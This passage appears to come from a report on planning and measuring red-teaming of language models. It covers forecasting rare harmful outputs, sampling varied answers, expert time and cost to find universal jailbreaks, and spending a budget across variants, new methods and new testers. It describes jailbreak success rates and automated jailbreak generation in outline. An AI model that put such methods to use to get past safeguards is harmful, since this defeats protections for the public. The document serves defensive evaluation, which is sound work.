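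Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using machine-written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. Forecasts were also fairly accurate in a smaller test that used sampled answers.

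This lets developers compare two models that both score zero, and estimate what a hundred times as many similar attacks would reveal. It assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test and that attackers do not adapt. A forecast of low risk based on one generator's attacks therefore doesn't cover a new attack family.

In a March 2026 study, Hajra and colleagues searched for rare unsafe answers by keeping the requests fixed and varying the answers. Their method generates 1,024 short partial answers to a request, repeatedly discards those that resemble others, and completes the few that remain. Across four open models and four sets of harmful requests, 16 answers chosen this way included an unsafe one for 83% of requests, compared with 45% for 16 ordinary samples. With 64 answers, the figures were 96% and 70%. A team that samples one answer per attack could therefore see a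 plateau partly because it sampled too few answers.

The varied answers were also better training material. Before further training, 64 ordinary samples per request produced at least one unsafe answer for 75% of requests. This fell to 36% after training on unsafe answers from ordinary sampling and to 24% after training on the varied ones. Training on answers from a third method, which encourages differences in wording, lowered it only to 41%. Variety may not explain the whole difference, because the new method also usually found more unsafe answers.

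Changing the attack method can work better than drawing more samples. On a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, 64 ordinary samples produced an unsafe answer for 15% of requests, and 1,024 samples did so for 56%. Adding a short, well-known phrase to each request raised the rate to 99% with only 64 samples.

### How long an expert needs for a first break

A team can also measure how long skilled people take to break a model for the first time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. The second took more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute has still found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

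The time needed for a jailbreak applies only to the kind of request tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute attributes most such differences to how much work a developer puts into its defences and where it uses them. A team that averaged these times could miss an area that had barely improved.

In May 2026, The Decoder reported that the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. According to Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

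FAR.AI measures the cost of breaking a model instead of the time it takes. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported tests of four models under identical conditions for chemical, biological and cyber misuse. The testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The result for Sol is compatible with the institute's findings, because the testers, methods and versions differed. It shows why a team shouldn't treat one passed test as evidence that nobody can break the model.

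A single break time is also a very noisy measurement. Suppose two models are equally hard to break and breaks arrive at random at a constant rate. The chance that the second takes at least $r$ times as long as the first is

$$\frac{1}{1+r}.$$

A doubling would happen by luck a third of the time, so it is weak evidence that training helped. A fortyfold increase would happen by luck only 2.4% of the time. Several experts working separately would give a much better estimate, especially if they kept going after their first success, because later breaks show whether there are other weaknesses.

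New tools can make old measurements of how long a model takes to jailbreak obsolete. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. With such a tool, an expert who once needed seven hours to jailbreak a model may need less, even if the model hasn't changed.

### People run out of ideas too

Human attackers also bring diminishing returns, at least when they keep working on the same target. The best data come from ordinary software. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bug-bounty programmes on HackerOne. Within a single programme, how often researchers reached their $k$-th bug fell as $k^{-1.85}$, which implies that a researcher was about 70 times less likely to reach a tenth bug than a first. Rewards rose for later finds, but not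 by enough to compensate.

Adding people worked better. The number of bugs found in a programme grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues attribute this to each person's distinctive skills and way of thinking, which soon stop producing new results on one piece of software. They advise organisers to spend more on recruiting newcomers than on keeping people who have already done well.

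This does not prove that another hour from a newcomer is more productive than another hour from a veteran, because the study had no data on hours worked. Well-known companies with more bugs or better prizes may attract more people, which would make the crowd look more productive than it is. Some security researchers also left because a new programme offered easier money, not because they had run out of ideas.

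Moving people to new targets may work nearly as well as replacing them. Across all 35 programmes combined, the frequency of a researcher's $k$th bug fell only as $k^{-1.05}$, which makes a tenth bug about 11 times less likely than a first. An experienced red-teamer who has stopped finding anything in a chatbot might therefore do well on its new browser tool. Maillart and colleagues also suggest drawing attention to major software updates, which bring new code to examine.

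Success is very uneven, which is a reason to keep the best people. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) reports that, in data from HackerOne and Facebook, the 7% of participants with at least ten bugs earned 1,622 bounties and the other 93% earned 2,523. Those in the smaller group averaged more than eight times as many bounties each, but the rest still earned 61% of the total. Success was even more uneven among the crowd that Anthropic hired in 2022.

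These counts measure successes, and a prolific attacker may repeat one idea, as did the Gray Swan contestant who wrote 63 near-identical attacks. A developer choosing whom to invite back should count the attack families each person found first. It can also apply the Good–Turing idea to people. If 200 contestants took part and 30 families each had only one finder, the next similar contestant should add about 0.15 new families on average. The developer can compare this with the number of new families its current testers found in their most recent hours, a comparison missing from the bounty data.

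### Choosing between variants, a new method and new people

Taken together, the measurements suggest a rule for spending the next part of a budget.

| What the team observes | What to try next |
|---|---|
| Fresh attacks from a known family succeed less often each time the data grow | More variants of that family, with harmless lookalikes |
| Known families rarely work, but an adaptive search still breaks the model with familiar ideas | A learning attacker, or a stronger search |
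| The attacker never produces a kind of attack that someone can describe and a program can score | A new automated method built to produce it |
| Automated methods keep finding the same families, while outsiders find others | New people, or the same people on a new target |
| The product gains a new tool or a new place where strangers' text can enter | People first, then automation once they have defined the tests |

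Costs can change the ranking of sources. If $u$ is the estimated chance that a source's next working attack is from a new family, and $c$ is the cost of obtaining and checking a working attack, the expected cost of the next new family is about $c/u$. If an automated attack costs $0.20 and a contest attack costs $5, the earlier estimates of 2% and 15% give a cost per new family of $10 for automation and about $33 for the contest. Automation is cheaper for now, even though its attacks are much less likely to be new. Once its chance of a new family falls to 0.2%, its cost per new family rises to $100 and the contest becomes cheaper.

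A new attack family is worth more if real attackers are likely to use it, if it could cause serious harm, or if training on it protects against other families. A team should therefore weigh $c/u$ against those benefits, including staff review time in $c$. It also makes sense to keep some people searching even while automation is cheaper, because the team can't estimate what outsiders would find without occasionally asking them to look.

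Jones and colleagues ran a small experiment on a related choice, in which a red team with a fixed budget could buy many requests from a cheap model or fewer from a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. Forecasts based on small samples from both models identified the better option in 63% of 223 settings. Always choosing the option that was more often better would have been right in 54%. When the true risks differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Small trials can thus help a team spot large differences, but they are a weak guide when the options are close.

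That experiment compared two generators of similar requests, and its goal was to find the most dangerous one. None of these studies followed a developer that used such a rule to divide its budget between variants, new methods and new people. Different teams may not agree closely enough on attack families for their Good–Turing estimates to be comparable. The advice to recruit newcomers comes from people looking for bugs in conventional software, many of them without today's AI tools. Whether finding a new family makes a model safer is also uncertain, because the benefit depends on how far training on that family carries over to the next one.
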